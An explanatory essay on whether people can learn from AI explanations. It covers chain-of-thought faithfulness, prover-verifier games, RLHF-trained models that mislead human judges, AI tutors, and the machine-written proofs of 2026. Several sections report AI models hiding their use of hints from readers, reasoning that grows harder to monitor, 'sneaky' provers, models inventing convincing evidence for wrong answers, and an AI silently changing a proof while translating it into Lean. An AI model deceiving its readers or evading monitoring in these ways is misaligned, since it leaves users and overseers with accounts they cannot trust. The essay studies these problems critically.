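These rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75 percent in Young's experiment, almost twice its earlier score, probably in part because his hints were more explicit. A second method of judging the same chains of thought raised the overall rate from 70 to 83 percent, and one model's rate from 68 to 99 percent.

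Some of the switches may also have happened by chance. Young's sixth kind of hint only moved the wrong option to the top of the list, and just 186 answers switched to it. If as many answers switched by chance when the hint was about an earlier conversation, the true rate for that hint would be about 50 percent instead of 36.

People who read only the final answer learn much less about the hints. A keyword search found signs of the hint in about 88 percent of the chains of thought but only 29 percent of the answers that followed. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the information, but the models may just leave most of their reasoning out of a short answer.

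Newer models don't always do better. DeepSeek's newer model acknowledged more hints than DeepSeek-R1, but in September 2026 OpenAI reported that its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

### Learning from an unfaithful explanation

A student who asks a model about chemistry mainly wants to learn chemistry. Suppose the model takes the answer from a tag in the prompt and then writes a correct derivation. The derivation is unfaithful because the model didn't get the answer that way, but the student can check each step and learn from it as they would from a textbook. Mathematicians also publish proofs without the guesses and failed attempts that led to them. An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes $g$, the rule the model follows, but the student wants to know $f$, the truth about the subject. A faithful explanation can even teach something false if the model used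 a bad rule.

Explanations can be right about the subject even when their faithfulness rate is low. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) compares correct hints, incorrect hints and no hints, and counts a response as unfaithful if the model adopts a hint without mentioning it, even a correct one. Young also describes a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. A reader could still learn from an explanation that leaves out a helpful hint if its reasoning is sound. In Young's own experiment, though, every changed answer was wrong, so any argument the model gave for it supported a false conclusion.

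Unfaithful explanations are more dangerous when the reader can't check the reasoning. People trust a superhuman model because of its record, but that record comes from the process that produces its answers. If the explanation describes some other process, the record is no evidence that the stated reasons are good. For example, a model might recommend an excellent chess move and explain that it gains space, even though it chose the move for another reason. A player who followed the advice would do well in that game but might play worse later by trying to gain space in the wrong positions. The player would have to test the stated reason on new positions before relying on it.

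### Whether people can follow the reasons

People can misinterpret an explanation even if everything in it is true. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit limit. Each person saw three standard kinds of chart explaining one applicant's score. They mostly read the charts correctly but drew conclusions that the charts didn't support.

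Some questions tested simulatability by asking people to predict the network's output for a changed input. One chart showed how the score would change as a single fact about the applicant varied, and all nine people could use it to say whether the score would rise or fall. All nine also assumed the same pattern would hold for other applicants, which the chart didn't show. Another chart showed how much each fact had raised or lowered the current score. Four people used it to predict what would happen if one of those facts changed, although the chart didn't contain that information.

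Seeing all three charts together didn't reliably correct these mistakes, and people sometimes thought one chart confirmed what they had misread in another. The charts were calculated from the network rather than produced by a language model describing its own reasoning. But readers may also draw conclusions that a written explanation doesn't support, especially if it doesn't state which cases it covers.

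Long chains of thought can also be hard to follow. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) tests how easy they are to follow, using weaker language models in place of people. The researchers gave a weaker model longer and longer portions of a stronger model's reasoning and measured how often the weaker model then got the right answer. Across 84,396 chains of thought from 12 models, the leading open models did relatively badly on this test.

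### Training a model to convince a weaker checker

Training a model only to get right answers can make its reasoning harder to read. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems and rewarded only correct final answers. The model got better at the problems, but its solutions grew longer and worked through each problem in several ways. Eventually the solutions became largely unintelligible, though they still ended in the right answer. People given 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct were slower and less accurate with these solutions than with ones written before the training.

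The researchers then added a much smaller model, the verifier, which learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They trained the larger model, the prover, to play two roles. In the helpful role, it had to write correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In the sneaky role, it had to write wrong solutions that convinced the verifier. For a solution $z$, let $V'(z)$ be the verifier's score minus the average score for other solutions to the same problem in the same role. The prover's reward was

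$$R(z) = \begin{cases} V'(z) & \text{if } V'(z) > 0 \text{ and the solution suits the role} \\ -V'(z) & \text{if } V'(z) > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if } V'(z) \leq 0 \end{cases}$$

A solution fits the helpful role if it is correct and the sneaky role if it is wrong. The last line penalises any solution that is no more convincing than average, even if it is correct, so the prover gets little reward for a correct solution that the verifier can't follow. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on a mixture that included the latest solutions, so it had to learn to detect the newest ways of making wrong solutions convincing.

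People found the helpful solutions easier to check as the rounds went on. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as those from before the training, and far more of them were correct. But the prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

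Training worked with verifiers that used about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but it became unstable at a ten-thousandth. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues didn't tune every setting for the extreme sizes, but they suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check a solution however the prover writes it. If so, a superhuman model beyond some level of capability may be unable to make its reasoning checkable for people.

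The people in this experiment only had to verify solutions, and the researchers didn't test whether reading them helped anyone solve new problems.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes a way to avoid the trade-off. One model solves the problem, and a second, the translator, rewrites the finished solution to make it easier to check. In the experiments, this made solutions more readable without lowering accuracy, but the researchers left tests with people for future work. Even a perfect translation is faithful only to the solution the first model wrote, which may not match how that model reached its answer.

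### Wrong answers that people believe

Developers commonly train language models using people's ratings of answers. They train a second model to predict the ratings, then train the language model to produce answers that get high predicted ratings. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, can teach the language model to give correct answers, but it can also teach it to give answers that only look correct.

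In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two small models. One answered two-option questions about a long passage and argued for its choice. The other wrote computer programs. The researchers hired 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes per answer. Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes per program, and could run them on their own tests.

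For the questions, the researchers trained the model on predicted approval, using either judgements collected for this kind of task or general ratings from a chatbot website. They had no large collection of ratings for programs, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests. They chose this reward because people checking programs tend to try a few simple cases. The table shows how often people accepted a wrong answer or program as correct.

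| Task and training signal | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly got better at the tasks themselves. After training, the question-answering model defended wrong answers more consistently and invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics. The programming model wrote incorrect programs that passed every test people tried. These programs were more tangled, so people relied more on testing them and less on understanding the code. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

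The time limits made it hard for people to check the answers. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, which an average adult takes about 16 minutes to read. People who had only three minutes had to rely heavily on the model's argument. Someone judging a superhuman model's answer may have to do the same, even with unlimited time, if they don't know enough to check it.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) later examined the code behind these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They concluded that major bugs may explain much of the effect, because the bugs made the training unrealistic and easy for a model to exploit. They corrected the problems in one experiment and found no evidence for the original claim. According to their fuller write-up, this was the only setting they tried to replicate.

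The table's figures are therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary training on approval misleads people. The general risk doesn't depend on them, and the critics accept in a post introducing the review that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. A model rewarded for approval can earn it by writing a better explanation or a merely more convincing one, and developers who look only at approval can't tell which it has learned to do.

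### Teaching through conversation

A language model can ask questions to check whether someone has misunderstood its explanation, whereas a reader who misunderstands a written explanation may never find out. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues argue in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) that researchers should use this ability to help people understand AI systems. In what they call agentic interpretability, the model keeps track of what the person knows and has misunderstood, and offers help without waiting for the person to ask the right question. The person in turn gains a better understanding of how the model works.

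Kim and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It might find that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow manoeuvring, then set puzzles slightly beyond what the player can solve alone. They borrow this way of choosing difficulty from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky. The player could also ask why a natural move fails, which the four grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions couldn't do.

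The tutor could also introduce new words for the machine's concepts. In earlier work, Kim and other researchers added words to a language model's vocabulary for ideas that ordinary words don't quite capture. One such word might mean "good" by the model's own standard for answers, which may differ from a person's. A person and a model could then use the word in conversation. Schut and colleagues struggled to describe AlphaZero's concepts, and a new word for such a concept would give the examples, questions and corrections a common label.

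Kim and colleagues suggest testing whether the learner can apply the concept to new cases. Suppose the machine can say whether a chess position $x_i$ is an example of a new concept. Write $c(x_i)$ for the machine's answer and $\hat{c}(x_i)$ for the learner's. The learner's score on $n$ new positions is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{I}[\hat{c}(x_i) = c(x_i)]$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't. A learner who agrees on 18 of 20 positions scores 0.9. This is a simulatability test for a single concept. If the machine has no way to give the right answer for a position, researchers can measure whether the player's Elo rating improves instead.

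It would be sensible to use both tests, because a learner could recognise the machine's concept perfectly without playing any better, or could gain rating points from general practice without learning the concept.

The paper is an argument for a research programme, and its examples are hypothetical. Xuan and colleagues provide some relevant evidence from a trial in which they assigned 316 people either to study a chart explaining a credit score or to study it and ask a chatbot about it. The full version of the chatbot pointed out when the chart couldn't answer a question, said why, and showed another chart that could. Everyone then took a test without the chatbot. People who had used it got 76 percent of questions right on one kind of chart, compared with 49 percent for those who saw only the chart. On another kind, the scores were 72 and 40 percent.

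The chatbot repeatedly told people what the charts couldn't show, so it may have taught them to answer "cannot tell" more often, which was correct for six of the ten questions. But their scores also rose on the other four, so they must have learned something about reading the charts. A version that stated a chart's limits without showing another chart helped less. The chatbot relied on prepared descriptions of each chart's limits, and ordinary software calculated the values it showed. Unlike a version of AlphaZero that explained itself in words, it didn't have to explain its own reasoning.

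### Whether the teacher can be trusted

A model that tracks a person's beliefs in order to teach them could also use that information to mislead them, with arguments they find convincing and mistakes they are likely to miss. Kim and colleagues accept that conversation may be the wrong tool if a model is deliberately deceptive, and recommend inspecting its internals when the stakes are high. They argue that most leading models don't yet show severe deception, so people should learn from them while they can.

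They also suggest combining the two approaches. Researchers could change a model's internals during a conversation and ask it to explain the effects, much as surgeons talk to patients during some brain operations. If the model's account conflicted with the change, researchers would have reason to distrust it. This might expose some lies, but only where researchers already understand the internals well enough to know what the right account would be.

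A language model tutor can be honest and still teach something false. Kim and colleagues point out that models often can't explain why they do well at one thing and badly at another, just as people speak their native language fluently without being able to state its grammar. Such a tutor could invent a plausible rule, teach it, write a quiz based on it and mark answers that follow it as correct. So the final test should come from a source other than the tutor, such as a separate chess engine or real games.

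If developers reward the tutor for satisfying learners, it may learn to give people only the feeling of understanding. Rewarding it for learners' scores on independent tests would be better, but testing people is slow and expensive. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of learners during development. That could save time, but in the teaching experiment on electrical circuits, language models gave high ratings to explanations that did not detectably help people.

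### Understanding the work or finishing it

People who work with AI agents can already choose whether to ask questions or just let the agent work. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals at a large technology company make this choice. They had 30 minutes to use an AI agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data didn't record who had left, so they had to construct a substitute for that information.

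When the researchers gave the agent the whole task at once, it tended to build the substitute from some of the facts about employees and then use those same facts to predict it. The resulting model looked more than 90 percent accurate but gave no information about who would leave. Fifteen of the 20 participants ended up with a working model, but 11 of those models had this kind of flaw, and none of the 11 participants noticed.

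The researchers then asked participants what they had built and what was missing from the data. People who scored above the midpoint had finished 30 percent of the required work on average, compared with 76 percent for the rest. Two designers finished everything but couldn't answer any of the questions. In the seven sessions the researchers classed as ending in understanding, people had asked the agent questions or criticised its work in detail. Some also worked in small steps, including a software engineer who gave the agent one step at a time because she found it hard to understand a lot of code at once.

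Ma and colleagues describe their findings as hypotheses for larger studies. Twenty people from one company did a single task and chose how to work. Five of the seven who reached understanding were already experts, so their prior knowledge may explain both the questions they asked and how much they understood. The scoring may also exaggerate the trade-off. It left out questions about parts a person hadn't built, so people who had built little were scored on fewer questions. One of the remaining questions was about the missing data, which the instructions had mentioned.

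Asking questions wasn't enough for everyone. A designer with little knowledge of data science spent the session asking about the concepts, built almost nothing, and couldn't recall the specifics afterwards. Ma and colleagues cite research suggesting that people need about seven rounds of practice to master one piece of knowledge, and half an hour with an agent leaves little time for that.

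## The machine-written proofs of 2026

People can learn from a mathematical proof even if it doesn't match the way a model found the result. A proof is also complete in a way that few other explanations are, because someone who follows every step can see that the theorem must be true without taking anything on trust.

In 2026 AI systems wrote proofs for two of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and software accepted the proofs before anyone had understood them. In earlier work, such as the theorem about knots, people got a hint from a network and then wrote the proof themselves. This time they started with a correct proof and had to work out how it worked.

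### Checking a proof without following it

Mathematicians had faced a milder version of this situation in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that any map can be coloured with four colours so that regions with a common border differ. Suppose some map needs five colours, and take the smallest such map. If it has a region with only three neighbours, we can shrink that region away, colour the smaller map with four colours, and put the region back in a colour that its neighbours don't use. The original map then needs only four colours, which is a contradiction. Appel and Haken drew up a list of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions, at least one of which must appear in the smallest map, and used a computer to show that each leads to a contradiction.

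No person could check all the cases in the proof of the four colour theorem by hand. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the proof in Coq, a language similar to Lean, which left very little room for doubt that the theorem was true. But people still had no better explanation for why four colours are enough than that all the cases work out.

The mathematician William Thurston discussed the episode in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. He thought the controversy arose because people wanted to understand the proof as well as know that it was right, and had little to do with doubts about the theorem. He believed the purpose of mathematics was to advance human understanding, and that counting proved theorems was a bad way to measure progress.

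Lean makes it possible to check a proof of almost any theorem without understanding it. It treats a theorem as a data type, like "whole number", and a proof as an object of that type. Checking a proof is then much like checking that a program meant to return a whole number can't return a word. A small program called the kernel checks each step against fixed logical rules. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that Lean has had bugs, like any software, but that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, which are unlikely to all share the same bug.

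People still have to confirm that the statement in the file is the theorem they care about, and that the proof doesn't rest on an added assumption. For a famous problem, both checks are quick. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, takes one line to state, however long a proof might be.

### A fluid that reaches infinite speed

The first of the two problems concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which engineers use to model the flow of liquids and gases. For a fluid that can't be compressed, they are

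$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu\,\Delta u + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0$$

Here $u$ is the fluid's velocity at each point, $p$ is the pressure, $\nu$ is the viscosity, which smooths out the motion, and $f$ is any outside force, such as stirring. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side adds up the forces on it. The second equation means fluid doesn't pile up anywhere.

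Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time. A real fluid can't do that, so an infinite speed would mean the equations had stopped describing the fluid. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered a million dollars for a solution. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that the official statement allows four routes to the prize. Versions A and B require a proof that smooth flows stay smooth forever, while C and D require a proof that a flow can break down and allow an outside force.

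On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a 166-page paper and a Lean version of its proof. The announcement, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), claims a proof of versions C and D of the problem. In the claimed solution, the fluid starts at rest, a smooth force acts on it, and its speed becomes infinite in a finite time while its total energy stays finite.

The problem is harder than the force makes it look. Anyone can invent a flow that speeds up without limit and then calculate the force that would produce it, by moving every term except $f$ to the other side of the equation. But the force must stay smooth, and one calculated this way will normally become infinite too. OpenAI's solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches into a long thin strand as it spins faster. The acceleration, pressure and viscosity terms become enormous, but they cancel so precisely that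 the remaining force stays smooth. The fast region also shrinks quickly enough to keep the energy finite.

A much simpler equation shows how speed can become infinite under a small force. Suppose a speed $x$ starts at zero and grows at the rate $x^2 + 1$, where the 1 is an outside force. The solution is $x = \tan t$, which becomes infinite at $t = \pi/2$, or about 1.57. At $t = 1.5$ the speed is about 14 and is growing at a rate of about 200, of which the force supplies only 1 and the speed itself supplies the rest. In a fluid, viscosity works against this kind of growth and pressure pushes fluid out of the way, so it is far harder to find a flow whose speed becomes infinite.

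The figures on how the system found the proof also come from OpenAI's announcement. The company started on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. It gave groups of AI agents different versions of each open problem. About 100 agents took roughly 50 hours to find a breakdown in the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents to Navier–Stokes, showed them the Euler result, and had its coding tool Codex collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The successful group, which had about 10,000 agents working at once, finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. An AI model took another 17 hours to produce and check the Lean version.

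The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) on the problem. An adult reading at an ordinary speed without a break would need nearly 800 years to read them all. So nobody will learn how the agents found the proof by reading everything they wrote, and people who want to understand the result have to rely on the paper and the code.

### What specialists got from the paper

Most mathematicians who commented in September believed the proof but had learned little from it. "The paper is not written for humans," Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). He complained that it didn't explain which parts were important, which were routine, or how its ideas fitted together. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. In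 Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*, the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink said he didn't think anyone had completely verified it "on the human side".

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University called the paper terribly written. He had been working on the same problem with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and was in a dispute with OpenAI over whether it had drawn on their work. OpenAI denies that it did. That is a reason to discount his opinion somewhat, but Gómez-Serrano's complaint is more specific and seems fair. A specialist who is told that 20 pages contain a routine estimate can treat them as one step. Without that guidance, a reader has to give every page the same attention, and 166 pages of dense argument contain far more steps than anyone can keep in mind.

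The problem also wasn't far beyond human mathematicians. The Fields medallist Martin Hairer told NPR that everyone had agreed it would be the next Millennium problem to be solved. So the ideas were probably not very unfamiliar to specialists, and the writing may have been a bigger obstacle to understanding than the mathematics.

Later events fit that explanation. In late October the mathematician Scott Armstrong reported that specialists had largely grasped the proof's main idea, about seven weeks after OpenAI published it. This is one expert's judgement, and grasping the main idea is much less than being able to defend every estimate. On 29 October, many of the leading mathematicians at a meeting at the Royal Society in London still criticised AI companies for releasing papers that people could hardly read.

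A specialist who understands the idea can explain how a smooth force can lead to infinite speed, which nobody could do in August. It is less clear whether specialists can use the idea elsewhere. The obvious new case is a fluid with no outside force. Scientific American described the forced version as solving the Clay problem as written but not as many experts imagine it, and reported doubts about whether the method could work without the force. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge claimed a breakdown with no force. But they had been pursuing their own approach since before September and also worked with AI, so their paper isn't good evidence of what people learned from OpenAI's.

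### When the code and the paper differ

On 6 October, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that the Lean code for OpenAI's paper proves the theorem, but uses a different argument from the paper's in at least two places. The code therefore hadn't checked the argument as written in the paper, though readers may have assumed it had.

They explain how this happens with an example from school algebra. The expression $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x$ is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a false proof of this fact, which factored the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. That factoring is wrong, because at $x = 0$ the expression is 1 but the product is −1. ChatGPT used the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the code. Someone who saw only that the code had passed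 might conclude that the written proof was sound.

In OpenAI's paper, one of the mismatches concerns an equation in which a function's rate of change in a fixed direction is known and the function itself has to be found. The method is to split the known function $F$ into waves and divide each wave by a number. Some of these numbers are very small, so the division magnifies some waves and makes the solution, written $N^{-1}F$, rougher than $F$. The paper and the code limit this roughness differently:

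$$\text{paper: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \leq C_m\|F\|_{C^{m+4}} \qquad\qquad \text{code: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \leq K_m\|F\|_{C^{m+5}}$$

Here $\|F\|_{C^m}$ is the largest value that $F$ or any of its first $m$ derivatives reaches, and $C_m$ and $K_m$ are constants. The code's statement depends on one more derivative of $F$ than the paper's, so it is slightly weaker. In the other example, which involves the pressure far from the vortex, the code splits the quantity differently and gets a different bound.

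Neither example shows that the paper is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about that. The first mismatch looks harmless, since the code evidently works with five extra derivatives and the paper's reason for needing only four, that a certain sum over waves is finite, seems correct. In *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026), Hansen says he thinks the code does reflect a solution to the problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

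An AI system produces the code by revising its Lean proof, with the written proof as a guide, until Lean accepts it. Nothing in this procedure tests whether the steps of the two proofs still match. If the written proof contains an error, the system can succeed only by departing from it. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities in such texts can be even harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. That result covers all possible texts, so it doesn't rule out a careful translation of a particular paper.

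This brings back the problem of faithfulness in a new form. A person who learns from the paper needs to know that it is right, even if it doesn't matter whether the proof matches the way the agents found it. They have to check the paper by reading it, or learn from the code, which is even harder to read. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, told the Royal Society meeting that the AI companies were doing only one part of the job.

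### The Riemann hypothesis in code

The second famous proof, of the Riemann hypothesis, had no paper. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and it concerns how the prime numbers are spread out. A 19th-century formula estimates how many primes there are below any given number. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and the estimate is about 130 too high. The hypothesis implies that the error never gets much larger than the square root of the number, which is 1,000 for one million.

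Riemann connected the error to the zeta function, which is

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

when the real part of the complex number $s$ is greater than 1, and which mathematicians have a standard way of extending to other values of $s$. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that at every other zero, the real part of $s$ is exactly one half.

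Computers had already confirmed this for trillions of zeros, and almost nobody doubted it. Many published theorems assume it is true. Mathematicians mainly wanted a proof for the new ideas it would contain. The mathematician Terence Tao said in a March interview quoted by Understanding AI that people prize such problems because they expect a solution to need a new kind of mathematics or an unexpected connection between existing kinds.

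On 20 November Alpöge posted a four-page note saying that he and Anthropic's model Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a broader version that deals with primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, where each term is 4 more than the last. He released Lean code instead of a paper. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), a Japanese report, counts 17,374,215 lines of code in 175,187 files and dates the serious work from 6 October to 16 November.

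Alpöge wrote that he had chosen the approach but that Claude had "far outpaced" him near the end. According to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), Claude's contributions included suggesting the length of a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another with different symmetries. Alpöge admitted to limited mastery of some of the mathematics. In a footnote quoted by Hindustan Times, he warned that his summary of Claude's parts of the argument "might make zero sense".

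So for a time, apparently, no person could explain the whole proof, not even the one who had announced it. People still established within a day that it was correct. On 21 November two groups certified both the statement and the proof. One was Lean's developer, the Lean Focused Research Organization, and the other was the Mathlib Initiative, which supports the library of proven mathematics that Lean users share. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they used several independent checkers. Two of these, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof.

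Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has kept a public record of his own checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He compiled every file, searched the code for hidden assumptions, and found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did much the same, and one of his checkers accepted the proof in just over three minutes.

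News reports also repeated a claim from Alpöge's note that the written proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. On 23 November he said this was a joke. Techno-Science (2026) notes that the joke was only about the written proof and that the 17 million lines of code are real.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Alpöge also admitted that the code was "full of garbage" and that he should have cleaned it up. On 25 November Luke Sernau and other Anthropic employees, again working with Claude, posted two shorter versions that prove the same theorems. One is meant to be readable and has about 300,000 lines, while the other is as compact as they could make it and has about 76,000. By the next day Rubinstein had checked the compact version with six different kernels, all of which accepted it. Sutherland has checked both versions.

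The shorter versions bring the code within reach of a patient reader. At five seconds a line, which is a fast pace for mathematics, the three would take:

| Version | Lines | Hours to read | Eight-hour days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17 million | 23,600 | 2,950 |
| Readable | 300,000 | 417 | 52 |
| Compact | 76,000 | 106 | 13 |

The original is more than 200 times as long as the compact version, so its length had very little to do with the theorem's difficulty. The same may be true of other machine explanations that are too long to read. An AI system whose proof only has to pass a checker is under no pressure to keep it short, and the first proof it finds may be far from the shortest. Alpöge expects most of his argument to be unnecessary.

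Lean also makes it unusually safe to shorten an explanation. Cutting a chapter from a textbook may remove something that a later chapter needs. Sernau and his colleagues could let Claude rewrite the proof drastically and have software confirm each time that it still proved the same theorems, though there is no such test for whether a shorter version is still clear.

A person may learn less from the 76,000 lines than from the 300,000. Lean lets an author replace a series of steps with an instruction for the software to find them. The instruction "ring", for example, proves an algebraic identity without showing any of the algebra. Using many such instructions makes code shorter, but a person who wants to follow it has to work out the missing steps. Removing intermediate results can also save lines, but a named intermediate result often shows the reader what a long calculation was for.

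The line counts also leave out Mathlib, the library the code builds on, which contains a lot of mathematics that a reader would already have to know. Five seconds a line is a guess at reading time, and someone could spend a day on one line that contains an unfamiliar idea.

### Rubinstein's unfinished exposition

Rubinstein has also started to write the proof out for people, with help from Claude, Codex and Google's Gemini. He posted a 164-page draft on 21 November, the day after Alpöge's announcement, and a 265-page version on 22 November. It covers the Riemann hypothesis but not the generalised version.

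The draft gives mathematicians an outline of the argument. The proof depends on what Rubinstein calls the main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes. The Riemann hypothesis follows from this inequality and two other estimates, which the draft does prove using published theorems. A number theorist can see from this outline where the difficulty lies, which would be hard to find out from 17 million lines of code.

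The main inequality is still the hard part. Rubinstein reduces it to thirteen hypotheses written in the classical language of the subject and works through the simplest case in full, but he doesn't prove any of the thirteen outright. The Lean development contains a complete proof of the theorem, so the result isn't in doubt, but a reader of the draft has to take the central part of the argument on trust.

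Here too, as Bastounis and colleagues warn, translating Lean code back into ordinary mathematics needs as much checking as the original translation into Lean. An AI system helping to write an exposition may supply a natural-looking argument that differs from the one in the code. Rubinstein's draft states which inputs it takes from the Lean development, which should make such differences easier to find. But only a person who reads the exposition critically can be confident that it is right, at least until someone translates it back into Lean step by step.

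### Proof digestion

Tao calls this kind of work proof digestion. It means reworking a correct proof until people can use its ideas. According to Yisu's (2026) summary in *AI × Learning*, Tao described a move from a scarcity of proofs to an abundance of them in a public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July. Before this move, the person who found a proof had usually understood it in the process. Once machines can find proofs, the slow part is verifying, understanding and absorbing them.

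Tao gave an example that month on his blog, What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial functions that take several complex numbers to the same number of complex numbers. The conjecture is that if a certain determinant is a non-zero constant, which means the function can be undone near every point, then the function can be undone everywhere. A counterexample is easy to check by calculating the determinant and finding two different inputs that give the same output. But this check doesn't show how anyone could have thought of the function, or whether others like it exist. Someone who has digested the counterexample should at least be able to explain how a person could have thought of it, and perhaps build another counterexample.

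Digestion of the two Millennium proofs has only begun, and other claims are waiting behind them. Understanding AI reports that OpenAI released 706 results at once in October. On 26 October the company also said that a model had solved part of a third Millennium problem by proving that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe particles, exists in a rigorous mathematical sense. It has given the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced that it is correct before they release it. At the end of November the main claims stood as follows:

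| Claim | Who made it | Outside checks | What people can explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with a force | OpenAI | Lean code compiles, and experts generally accept it | The main idea, according to Armstrong |
| Navier–Stokes without a force | Buckmaster and Alpöge | None reported, and a data file needed for one step is missing | Too early to tell |
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge, with Claude | Several independent checks, all passed | An outline, with the central inequality unproved in prose |
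| Yang–Mills existence | OpenAI | None public | Nothing public |

The Clay Institute has not awarded a prize for any of these. Its rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two years and to have won general acceptance. On 11 September it said that the Navier–Stokes problem had "apparently been settled" but that its review would be unhurried. OpenAI has said it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

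### What an undigested proof is worth

Mathematicians disagree about whether anyone should publish a proof they can't explain. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release one he didn't fully understand. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, also thinks understanding is the goal, but he defended Alpöge and wrote, "Now the work on RH can begin." He compared Alpöge to someone who finds the right volume in a library of every possible book and takes it off the shelf, without claiming to have written it in the usual sense.

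The value of such a proof depends a good deal on what people knew before. Nobody was sure whether the Navier–Stokes equations could break down, so mathematicians learned something new from a bare certificate, and anyone trying to prove that flows always stay smooth could stop (at least when a force is allowed). The certificate for the Riemann hypothesis confirmed what nearly all of them already believed. It also made the theorems that had assumed the hypothesis unconditional, which is a real gain. But as Maynard told The New York Times, "We really wanted to know why it was true."

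Publishing the code seems so far to have helped people understand it, which weakens Conrad's objection. Within six days of the announcement, other people had checked the proof, shortened it and begun to explain it. They could not have done this if Alpöge had kept it to himself until he had mastered the mathematics. The secrecy around the Yang–Mills proof prevents outsiders from doing the same, although the committee has reason to be cautious, because without a public check the proof could be wrong.

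A more serious objection is that machine proofs may remove the reason to do the work that leads to understanding. Tao, in remarks quoted by Willison (2026), warned that good open problems are being used up like a non-renewable resource. A rumour that someone is making progress can now set off a huge AI effort that settles the problem before the original project reaches its full potential. He fears that mathematicians will respond by keeping promising ideas to themselves.

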